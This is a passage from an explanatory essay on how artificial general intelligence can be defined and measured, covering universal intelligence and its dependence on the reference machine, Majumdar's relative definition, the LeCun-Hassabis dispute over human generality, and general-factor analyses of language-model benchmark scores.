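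| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325. The chess program scores 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 + 1/64, or about 0.091. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner because it misses even trivial patterns outside chess.

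Complexity in this measure is not the same as difficulty, since an extremely complicated environment may give the full reward whatever the agent does. The measure also has no threshold, so it can rank agents but not determine which of them are AGI. AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, achieves the maximum score. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

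People may still want something else from a general machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for their weights. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of the planet would do better on Earth than AIXI. People would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI at anything unrelated to driving.

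### How far the reference machine can change the ranking

The main objection is that complexity depends on the reference machine. Suppose someone builds a new machine on which the one-bit program "0" runs chess, and every other program consists of a "1" followed by the old program. The new machine can still run everything the old one could. The two button games now take 3 and 4 bits instead of 2 and 3, and chess takes 1 bit instead of 6, so the weights become 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2. The agents behave exactly as before:

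| Reference machine | Learner | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.325 | 0.091 |
| New | 0.163 | 0.538 |

The chess program now wins easily. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how serious this problem can be.

In one proof, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to no further reward, and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. They then choose a weighting that gives this environment nearly all the weight and every other computable environment a little. AIXI, the most intelligent possible agent on the original weighting, now scores close to 0, while agents that start differently score close to 1. They also prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some weighting of this kind.

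Changing the reference machine does much less harm when the task is only to predict. A predictor of a computable sequence sees the right answer after each guess, so a different machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose AIXI's reference machine gives very short programs to environments that punish any departure from some policy with permanent minimal reward. AIXI will then follow that policy as long as it yields tolerable reward, and will never find out that the punishment does not exist.

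Legg and Hutter replied by proposing to use only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would barely change the ranking of highly intelligent agents, which is plausible, but they did not prove it. Requiring simplicity may also not exclude every bad machine. The extra code that Leike and Hutter use to favour a policy grows with the policy's complexity, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy, so a machine that favours it may take little extra code to build. Judging whether a machine is simple also requires another machine as a standard. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried to find a natural standard based on how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the attempt failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

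According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), complexity theorists usually avoid the problem by relying only on results that hold for every universal machine. That works for prediction, but Leike and Hutter found very few such results about AIXI. Ebtekar and colleagues instead measure simplicity relative to the information someone already has. For example, the phrase "Text of *Hamlet*" completely describes the play only to a reader who has a copy. They prove that another predictor can outperform theirs only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. Their answer is attractive, but it makes simplicity depend on a point of view.

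The formula is still meaningful, because every agent has a definite score once someone names the machine. Nobody would choose a machine with chess built in unless they cared unusually about chess. But the proofs show that the formula cannot replace a decision about which tasks matter, because choosing the machine is such a decision, though a less obvious one than choosing a list of weights.

### A definition that nobody can compute

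Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. The calculation requires K(μ), the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ. No general method can find this length, partly because some shorter candidate programs may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones will (the halting problem).

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern that could be used to compress it, although no test can check for every pattern. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison suits AGI, because someone could likewise build a system that passes a fixed benchmark without being general. It defends the measure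 as an ideal, but checking a real system still requires a test.

Testers can approximate the score by generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and averaging an agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Hernández-Orallo (2026) addressed both objections in *Artificiality's First Exam*. His test uses Kt, a computable relative of complexity that adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps, the sum is 20 + 10 = 30 bits.

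Hernández-Orallo's reference machine is a language model, so a "program" can be a phrase in ordinary language. One item begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the hidden program is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". That program is simple for a model that knows geography but would be very complex for a bare computer. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, and they did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Some items were much too hard for the strongest model, even though a much weaker one had certified the answers.

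The test's definition of simplicity explicitly depends on human culture, which is reasonable for anyone interested in tasks that people care about. The test is narrower than universal intelligence because finding the pattern in a sequence requires no action in a changing environment.

### Majumdar's relative definition

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition. They argued that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Majumdar does include resources, and defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget that limits computing, memory, practice, time and the use of tools. On this account, the statement "this system is an AGI" is incomplete unless all four are specified.

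The definition has nine conditions. The most basic is breadth, which requires the system to reach a set score with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn from the distribution, where δ is the allowed failure rate. Others require the system to adapt within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills, and estimate its chance of success accurately.

Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a single task that the system does well, then on a single task that it does badly. The result follows from defining AGI relative to a distribution, and nobody would use a single task to test generality. The practical worry is that two sensible distributions might give different results for the same system.

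People who cannot agree on one distribution of tasks could require success under every reasonable one. Majumdar shows that if "reasonable" includes all distributions, a system's guaranteed average falls to its score on its worst task. Mild limits on the distributions prevent this. For example, if a system scores 0.9 on 99 tasks and 0 on one, its guaranteed average is 0 without limits, but 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 if no task may have more than 5% of the weight.

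Another theorem concerns fragility. According to the paper's abstract, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's status as an AGI. These changes move a little weight onto a task that the system fails. Suppose the definition tolerates a 5% failure rate and the system fails on 1% of tasks by weight. Moving a fraction s of the weight raises its failure rate to 0.01 + 0.99s, which exceeds 0.05 only when s is more than about 4%. If the system already fails on 4.9%, a shift of about 0.1% is enough. Tiny changes therefore matter only to systems that are already close to the threshold, as with any pass mark. Experiments are needed to settle the important question of whether real systems break down when their tasks change slightly.

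Two of Majumdar's other conclusions do not follow from the mathematics. Majumdar argues that no system can be robust if some permitted change to the tasks noticeably lowers its performance. But the proof shows only that the system maintains its performance with probability less than 1, and the definition requires a probability of only 1 − δ. A system that gets worse on 1% of tasks still meets a 95% requirement. The theorem on transfer bounds the average gap between a system's score on n practice tasks and its true average by √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the system has absorbed about those particular tasks. Majumdar concludes that practice scores are unreliable when I is small, but the bound shrinks as I does, so a small I makes them more reliable. With 200 tasks and I = 1, for example, the average gap is at most 0.1.

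The undecidability result has a sounder basis, a theorem by the logician Henry Gordon Rice that limits what programs can determine about other programs. Given an AGI and any program P, one can build a system that first runs P, ignores the result, and then behaves like the AGI. If P runs forever, the system never starts behaving like the AGI, so it qualifies as an AGI if and only if P halts. A procedure that could correctly determine whether any given system is an AGI would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

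Sampling can still reveal a lot about one particular system. A system with a true failure rate of 5% or more would have less than a 1 in 160 chance of succeeding on 100 tasks drawn at random from the agreed distribution. Majumdar's own budget weakens the result further. With a finite list of tasks and a strict time limit, a tester could in principle run the system on every task and count a failure whenever time ran out, so the system that waits for P would fail.

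Majumdar also infers that an AI cannot improve itself by certifying that each new version is an AGI. This is true if the AI needs a method that never errs about any possible program. But the AI could test each version, or build only versions that it knows how to check. Engineers prove that particular programs meet their specifications, even though Rice's theorem also rules out a procedure that decides this for every program.

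## Whether human beings are generally intelligent

Many definitions of AGI assume that people are generally intelligent. Hassabis and Hendrycks, for example, describe a machine with people's mental abilities. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks the assumption is wrong. In late 2025, he said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes much of the exchange.

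### The case that people are specialists

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors published a fuller version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper begins with two reasons for calling humans general. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking, handling small objects and thinking abstractly, and people can also train for almost any specialism, from medicine to plumbing. It calls both circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it.

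The paper begins with evolution, which shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easier than chess because our ancestors depended on it, although it is much harder for a computer (a contrast known as Moravec's paradox). Programs that play far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time, are not particularly difficult to write. On the podcast, LeCun said people are limited at chess because looking ahead means exploring a branching tree of moves, and the brain has too little memory for that. People overlook such weaknesses because they think only of problems they can understand. LeCun expressed this as a tautology, that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine, in a talk covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*.

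LeCun had used a thought experiment for the same purpose in 2019, in an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. He imagined a device that shuffles the signals from the optic nerve's roughly one million fibres in a fixed way, so that neighbouring points in a scene arrive at distant parts of the visual cortex. He was sure that the cortex would never learn to see with the device in place, because the neurons that need to compare those points are not connected.

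LeCun also asked how many of the possible yes-or-no rules for sorting visual signals the cortex could compute. If each nerve fibre is either on or off, 3 fibres can carry 8 patterns, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label every pattern "yes" or "no". With 10 fibres there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways, and with a million there are 2^(2^1,000,000). He concluded that the cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

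The count is correct, but it applies to every physical system. Almost all of those rules are patternless tables with far more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer could store one either. Being unable to compute them does not make people more specialised than anything else. The shuffled eye is better evidence of specialisation, because some systems could cope with it. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so a computer with enough recordings of the shuffled signals could work out which ones come from neighbouring points.

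The charge of circularity is only partly right. If human abilities define "general", then "people are generally intelligent" is true by definition and is not evidence of anything. Such a definition can still work. From 1889 to 1960 a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre, and the unit was usable even though nobody could have discovered that the bar was a metre long. People also show that a physical system can have the breadth of human abilities, whatever that breadth is called, and a definition like Hendrycks's needs no other evidence that what it defines is possible.

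### What a Turing machine can learn

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to succeed in all computable environments. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the tasks it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He also argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

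Running a program is different from learning it. A person with pen, paper and unlimited patience can carry out any program, since each step is simple. A programmable calculator can too, if someone keeps adding memory, and nobody thinks the calculator is generally intelligent. In both cases someone has to supply the program, whereas a learner has to find it from experience. No computable learner can do that for everything computable.

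Shane Legg, who later founded DeepMind with Hassabis, proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. He allowed them unlimited time, storage and data, and required only that they eventually stop making mistakes. Any such program fails on the sequence in which each digit is the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a program guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. Continuing this way produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple pattern that the program gets wrong at every digit.

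A cleverer program fails on a different sequence, and a program that guesses at random does no better than a coin toss on the sequence built against it. Legg also proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier used an argument of this kind against Carnap's theory of inductive reasoning.

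If a computer could simulate a brain's learning, as Hassabis's comparison suggests, then the theorem applies to brains too and his claim is false as worded. This is only a minor problem for his claim, because the sequence that a particular person could not learn depends on the exact workings of that person's brain, and nobody is likely to come across it.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical objection. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but they think it would not matter if they were, because people have limited time, memory and attention. If a chess program examines 100 million positions before each move, someone working through it on paper at one position a minute, without sleeping, would take about 190 years to make one move. People therefore can't play chess this way in any useful sense.

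Hassabis also found it amazing that brains "evolved for hunter gathering" could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. This argument does not depend on unlimited resources.

### Pi, echoes and careers

Both sides' claims can be tested on particular tasks, but the result can depend on which tools people are allowed to use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, list things that people cannot do, including calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. John Machin calculated a hundred digits in 1706 with pen and paper and a formula he had devised. Majumdar also cites large-scale arithmetic as a task that people routinely fail and that is trivial for machines, but his definition of AGI includes a budget for tools, and whether people meet it depends on that budget. Tools also matter in the example of the shuffled eye. A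 visual cortex may never learn to undo the shuffling, but a person could write a program that does.

People can learn a good deal of echolocation, which is one of the paper's examples of a task that animals perform and people cannot do at a high level. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The learners clicked with their mouths and used the echoes to judge the size and orientation of objects and to find their way around. Both groups improved considerably on every measure. Some learners did about as well as blind experts who had used echolocation daily for more than ten years, and the learners could also apply the skill to tasks they had not practised. Bats are still better and can judge distance to within a millimetre or less, which *Human Click-Based Echolocation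 of Distance* attributes partly to the ultrasound in their calls. So people can learn a skill that hardly any of them use, but human mouths and ears limit how good they become.

A newborn could grow up to be a surgeon or a sailor. This is evidence about what people can learn, not about what any one person can do, since the newborn can do neither job yet and no adult has time to master every occupation. The paper accepts that people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". But nobody evolved to replace a heart valve or navigate by sextant. Surgery does use hands, eyes and planning that evolved for other purposes, but if that is enough to put it inside the evolved range, then the range includes whatever people turn out to be able to learn, and the claim that they cannot learn things outside it also becomes circular.

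### General compared with what

Words such as "fast" need a comparison class. A cheetah is fast compared with other animals and slow compared with aircraft, and there is no further question of whether it is *really* fast. The paper treats "good at chess" differently when it says that Carlsen is good only by human standards and not objectively. This implies that he fails to meet some other kind of standard, but chess programs are just another comparison class.

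Whether people count as "general" also depends on the standard used. Measured against the set of all computable functions, neither people nor anything else is general. People are bound to look general on a list of tasks chosen because people do them. Comparing people with other animals and existing machines is more informative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or at the centre of a star, and they see no neutral way to weight all possible goals and environments. They still consider chess machines and self-driving cars narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) similarly distinguishes general intelligence from specialised abilities such as bats' echolocation. Some rankings can therefore be clear even though no single scale covers every case.

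Most of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about what human intelligence should be compared with. Neither disputes that people build aircraft or that computers beat Carlsen at chess, and LeCun even expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter describes a reasonable position close to LeCun's, which would be a "purely terminological" complaint about the name "AGI". But part of the disagreement is about how much people can learn beyond what evolution prepared them for, in a normal lifetime and with ordinary tools. That is a factual question, and surgery, sailing and echolocation all suggest that people can learn a great deal.

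### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues require three things of a definition that is meant to guide AI research. It must be *feasible*, so that the goal is possible in theory. It must be *consistent*, so that anything it calls general really is general. And it must be *assessable*, with a clear way to measure progress. They find that every well-known definition they examine fails at least one of these:

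| Definition | Failure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human thought is not general |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: acquire skills efficiently | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human thought general only "in a limited sense" |
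| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Needs more than finite resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Covers every computable environment |
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent; not assessable | Covers only paid work; the set of tests would keep growing |

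OpenAI's definition has two failures because the original table lists it twice, once under the name of Morris and colleagues, although they had rejected purely economic definitions.

No definition of general intelligence can meet the paper's criteria. A definition that covers every task is not feasible, and one that covers fewer is not consistent, because the paper takes "general" to mean "covering everything". People seldom use the word that way. A general hospital treats many kinds of illness and sends some patients elsewhere, and it is no contradiction to call it general "in a limited sense".

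The paper is also too quick to call these definitions infeasible. Morris and colleagues require a wide range of tasks, not all tasks, and Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score without requiring a high one. The paper argues that a finite supply of energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others, but someone who learns to read can then learn law and cooking from books. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, though it can also hurt when they compete.

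Its replacement for AGI is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. SAI is measured by how quickly a system learns new skills.

Taken literally, this definition is not feasible either. An adult who knows noughts and crosses never loses, so no machine can play it better. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would solve the problem. It is less clear whether SAI is one system or many. The paper's slogan is that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry, and the consultant Eric Siegel, in Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, understands SAI as tackling one task at a time. The most sensible reading is that copies of one learner could train for different jobs, like the child who could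 become a surgeon or a sailor. That may well be feasible, but SAI then meets the demand for consistency mainly by avoiding the word "general", since a learner that can take up any human task has most of what people mean by generality.

Siegel thinks the best part of the proposal is its measure, speed of adaptation. To use this measure, testers still have to decide which tasks count and how much weight to give each one.

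The paper does not give those weights. Its abstract limits the human tasks to "anything important that we can do", but its formal definition includes any human task. Tasks that people cannot do must have "utility", which the paper says it has not precisely defined. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as options, and calls the choice "largely orthogonal" to its argument. The choice matters for testing, however, because which system ranks first can depend on it. If utility means economic value, SAI also relies partly on the idea that made OpenAI's definition fail.

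How fast a system learns a skill also depends on what it already knows. A system that picked up the skill in its original training would need no time to learn it, so a test of speed alone would give the best score to memorised knowledge. Chollet's definition, which the paper names as the closest to its own, avoids this by accounting for a system's built-in knowledge and experience.

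## Whether there is one general ability or many

Choosing and weighting tasks would matter much less if success at all of them depended on a single ability. Testers could measure that ability with whatever tasks were convenient, and a definition of AGI could state how much of it a machine needs. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that all the tests draw on a single ability, "general intelligence", which psychologists now call *g*.

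Psychologists have confirmed the pattern many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. Later researchers placed broad abilities such as memory and reasoning beneath *g*, and Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from that work. But the pattern has several possible explanations, and most of them don't require a single general ability.

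### How to calculate a general factor

The arithmetic is the same for people and machines. Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. In three of these tests, a model has to choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, solve school word problems in arithmetic, or answer questions about passages on European history. The scores correlate as follows:

| | Common sense | Word problems | History |
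|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| History | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 |

The first principal component summarises the table in one number per model. To calculate it, we first rescale each test so that its scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which gives the three tests a total variance of 3. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could raise the variance by using bigger weights.

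Equal weights give the first component a variance of 1 + 2 × (0.58 + 0.79 + 0.68)/3, or about 2.367. The best possible weights, roughly 0.58, 0.55 and 0.60, raise this only to 2.370. The component accounts for 2.37/3 = 79% of the total variance. The figure would be 33% if the tests were uncorrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated. Saying that the first component is large therefore adds little to saying that the average correlation is high.

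Factor analysis goes further and assumes that each test score reflects partly a hidden variable, called the factor, and partly something specific to the test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.96 reproduce the correlations in the table. For example, 0.82 × 0.71 = 0.58. The factor accounts for 70% of the variance, which is the average of the squared loadings. The principal component's 79% is higher because it also includes some of what is specific to each test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, prefers factors for this reason.

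A single general factor can usually explain the correlations among three tests, but it may not explain those among twelve. Ilić and Gignac used twelve tests and found that one factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a second for knowledge and reading, and allowed extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor in this larger model accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

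### A summary or a cause

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric *g*", a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity proposed as their cause. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested it is the brain's speed or efficiency. Three other theories include psychometric *g* without assuming a single cause.

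The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory from 1916, in which the mind has a huge number of small, independent elements. Each test uses many of them, and tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. Suppose there are 1,000 elements that vary equally between models, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. The common-sense test uses 674 of them at random, the word problems 499 and the history test 926. The first two tests share about 336 elements, so their correlation is 336/√(674 × 499) = 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.79 for common sense and history, and 0.68 for word problems and history. Thomson's theory reproduces the table exactly as well as a single hidden ability does, so no analysis of the table can show which theory is right.

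Mutualism is the theory that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A large vocabulary makes explanations easier to follow, for example, and good reasoning helps people work out what new words mean. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* describes evidence for this from Rogier Kievit, who calls the meaning of *g* "still very much up for debate". Process overlap theory instead holds that each test requires several mental processes, and that a few of these, such as controlling attention, are required by many tests. Someone weak in one of those few will do worse on most tests, though no single process is general intelligence.

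Whatever its cause, *g* describes differences between people, not the number of abilities in one mind. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and seats than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of cars would find a strong general factor, even though brakes and engines are separate parts. If every car were identical, there would be no factor, because nothing would vary, but each car would work as before.

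Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to use "AGI" for the positive correlations among test scores instead of a level of ability. This matches how psychologists use "general intelligence", since *g* appears among people of low and high ability alike. But a population of very weak models could then show AGI, while one machine tested on its own could not, so the proposal doesn't answer most people's question of whether a particular machine qualifies. Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability", partly because none of their tests was spatial and partly because the models might be showing learned achievement rather than intelligence.

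### The general factor in AI models

The correlations between the 12 tests averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. Some of the difference comes from the tests, which were all verbal or mathematical. They also often had hundreds of questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. Larger models tended to have higher general scores, with a correlation of 0.54 between the score and the number of adjustable values in the model.

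Krakauer studied how the factor changes over time, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Many scores were missing, but 19 models had complete results on five of the benchmarks, and for these the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Release date inflates figures like this one. Take two old models and two new ones:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
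| Old B | 30 | 20 |
| New C | 80 | 90 |
| New D | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models the correlation is 0.95, because the newer models are better on both. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time from the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Every correlation remained positive, so the trend explains only part of the general factor.

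Krakauer names other differences from human testing. Models learn from much the same internet text, which may make their scores correlate even if they share no general mechanism. Companies also work to raise scores on known benchmarks. And benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score too close to the top to be told apart.

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a decline in the share of variance among models that the first component explains. On a set of four benchmarks, that share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the next six months, and 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. The last figure comes from only four models, so it means very little. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, the first component still explained at least 64% of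 the variance about one time in twenty, and with four models that would happen more often.

The fall from 92% to 77% on the five benchmarks between the first two of these periods is better evidence, though it is based on seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies building more specialised systems. Saturation could also have contributed, since average scores rose from 59% to 80%, and when models score close together near the top of a test, more of the difference between them is due to luck.

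The general factor has not disappeared. In July 2026, when reasoning models were common, Zhu took 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting, and found that the first component of their scores on 12 benchmarks accounted for 79% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. These studies used different benchmarks from Krakauer's, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the factor has collapsed.

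Krakauer also argues that abilities now trade off against each other. After he subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the subtraction itself makes a result like this almost certain. It leaves only each model's differences from its own general level on each benchmark. Because the weights are nearly equal, these differences add up to about zero, so a model above its level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five benchmarks and equally spread differences, the average correlation should be about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

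### How many factors, and why there is one large one

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. One common rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than a single test. A stricter one, parallel analysis, keeps only components larger than those that random data of the same size would usually produce. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second component had a variance of 1.49, which was above the first rule's threshold of 1 but below the 1.92 required by parallel analysis. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which was comprehension. Another study cited by Zhu found eight.

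Zhu therefore hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or involve using tools, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain became a loss when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. One number captures most of the differences between current models, but probably not quite all of them.

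In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the first component of a larger but less complete set of benchmarks accounts for about half the variance. A weak second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", favours models that are good at carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

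The article describes two worlds that would produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work to improve, but companies do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. The cars with better brakes and better engines are an example of the contingent world.

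For AGI, the difference between these worlds matters more than the percentages. In the deep world, a high general score is a reason to expect success at tasks that nobody has trained the model for or tested it on, whereas in the contingent world it is a reason to expect success only at the kinds of task that developers worked on. Epoch AI sees some evidence for each. Early language models learned to predict words from ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks, which fits the deep world. Companies now spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which fits the contingent one, as does Claudiness.

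A benchmark of an ability that developers had never worked on could help show whether there is one general ability or many. If scores on it rose with models' general capability, that would favour a single general ability. But outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which abilities developers haven't worked on.

### Uneven profiles

Models can show a strong general factor even if their abilities are very uneven compared with people's. The factor reflects only differences between models, so it does not capture a weakness that all of them share.

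Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and 11 people a memory game, among other tests. The player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 when playing from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. All the models had the full record, but several scored near zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5 improved from 0.631 to 0.989 when a text description accompanied the pictures. The people mostly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they already had. The human sample was small, and newer models may do better, but the contrast is large.

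Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar" intelligence of beings that think like us. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence, so intelligence has a great many dimensions. They argue that two conclusions about evidence follow from this.

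A bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier label it as something absurd. Critics have taken such errors as proof that classifiers have not learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that did not. If intelligence were a single scale, one mistake that no person would make might place a machine far below us. On their view, the mistake shows that the machine has a blind spot, and testers have to find out how many others it has and how much they matter. For example, a machine that sometimes miscounts letters may still be a good lawyer, but one that loses track of what it has already done will fail at many kinds of work.

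The second conclusion extends Mitchell's point about the bar exam to IQ tests. People who solve the puzzles in these tests well tend to have other abilities too, but we cannot assume the same of machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right to warn against conclusions drawn from how abilities correlate in humans, but they go too far if they mean that a test score gives no information beyond its own domain. Researchers can measure these correlations directly in machines. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, nearly as high as the 0.79 within a category. Some of this correlation reflects release dates, but a model's score in one field is still useful evidence about how it compares with similar models in another.

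### Realists and pluralists

These disagreements reflect two views of what intelligence is, which Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call realism and pluralism in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Realists hold that intelligence is the same process in every system, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, and that no common scale can measure them all. Many researchers hold views between these two.

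Realists and pluralists can interpret the same results differently. When larger models improve at many tasks, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on the benchmarks people chose. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists tend to see a missing component that engineers can add, while pluralists tend to see a basic difference from human thought.

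Chilson and Schwitzgebel take the pluralist side. They imagine a "Model X" that weights every type of task and gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56. They argue that some equally plausible "Model Y" will always give a very different result.

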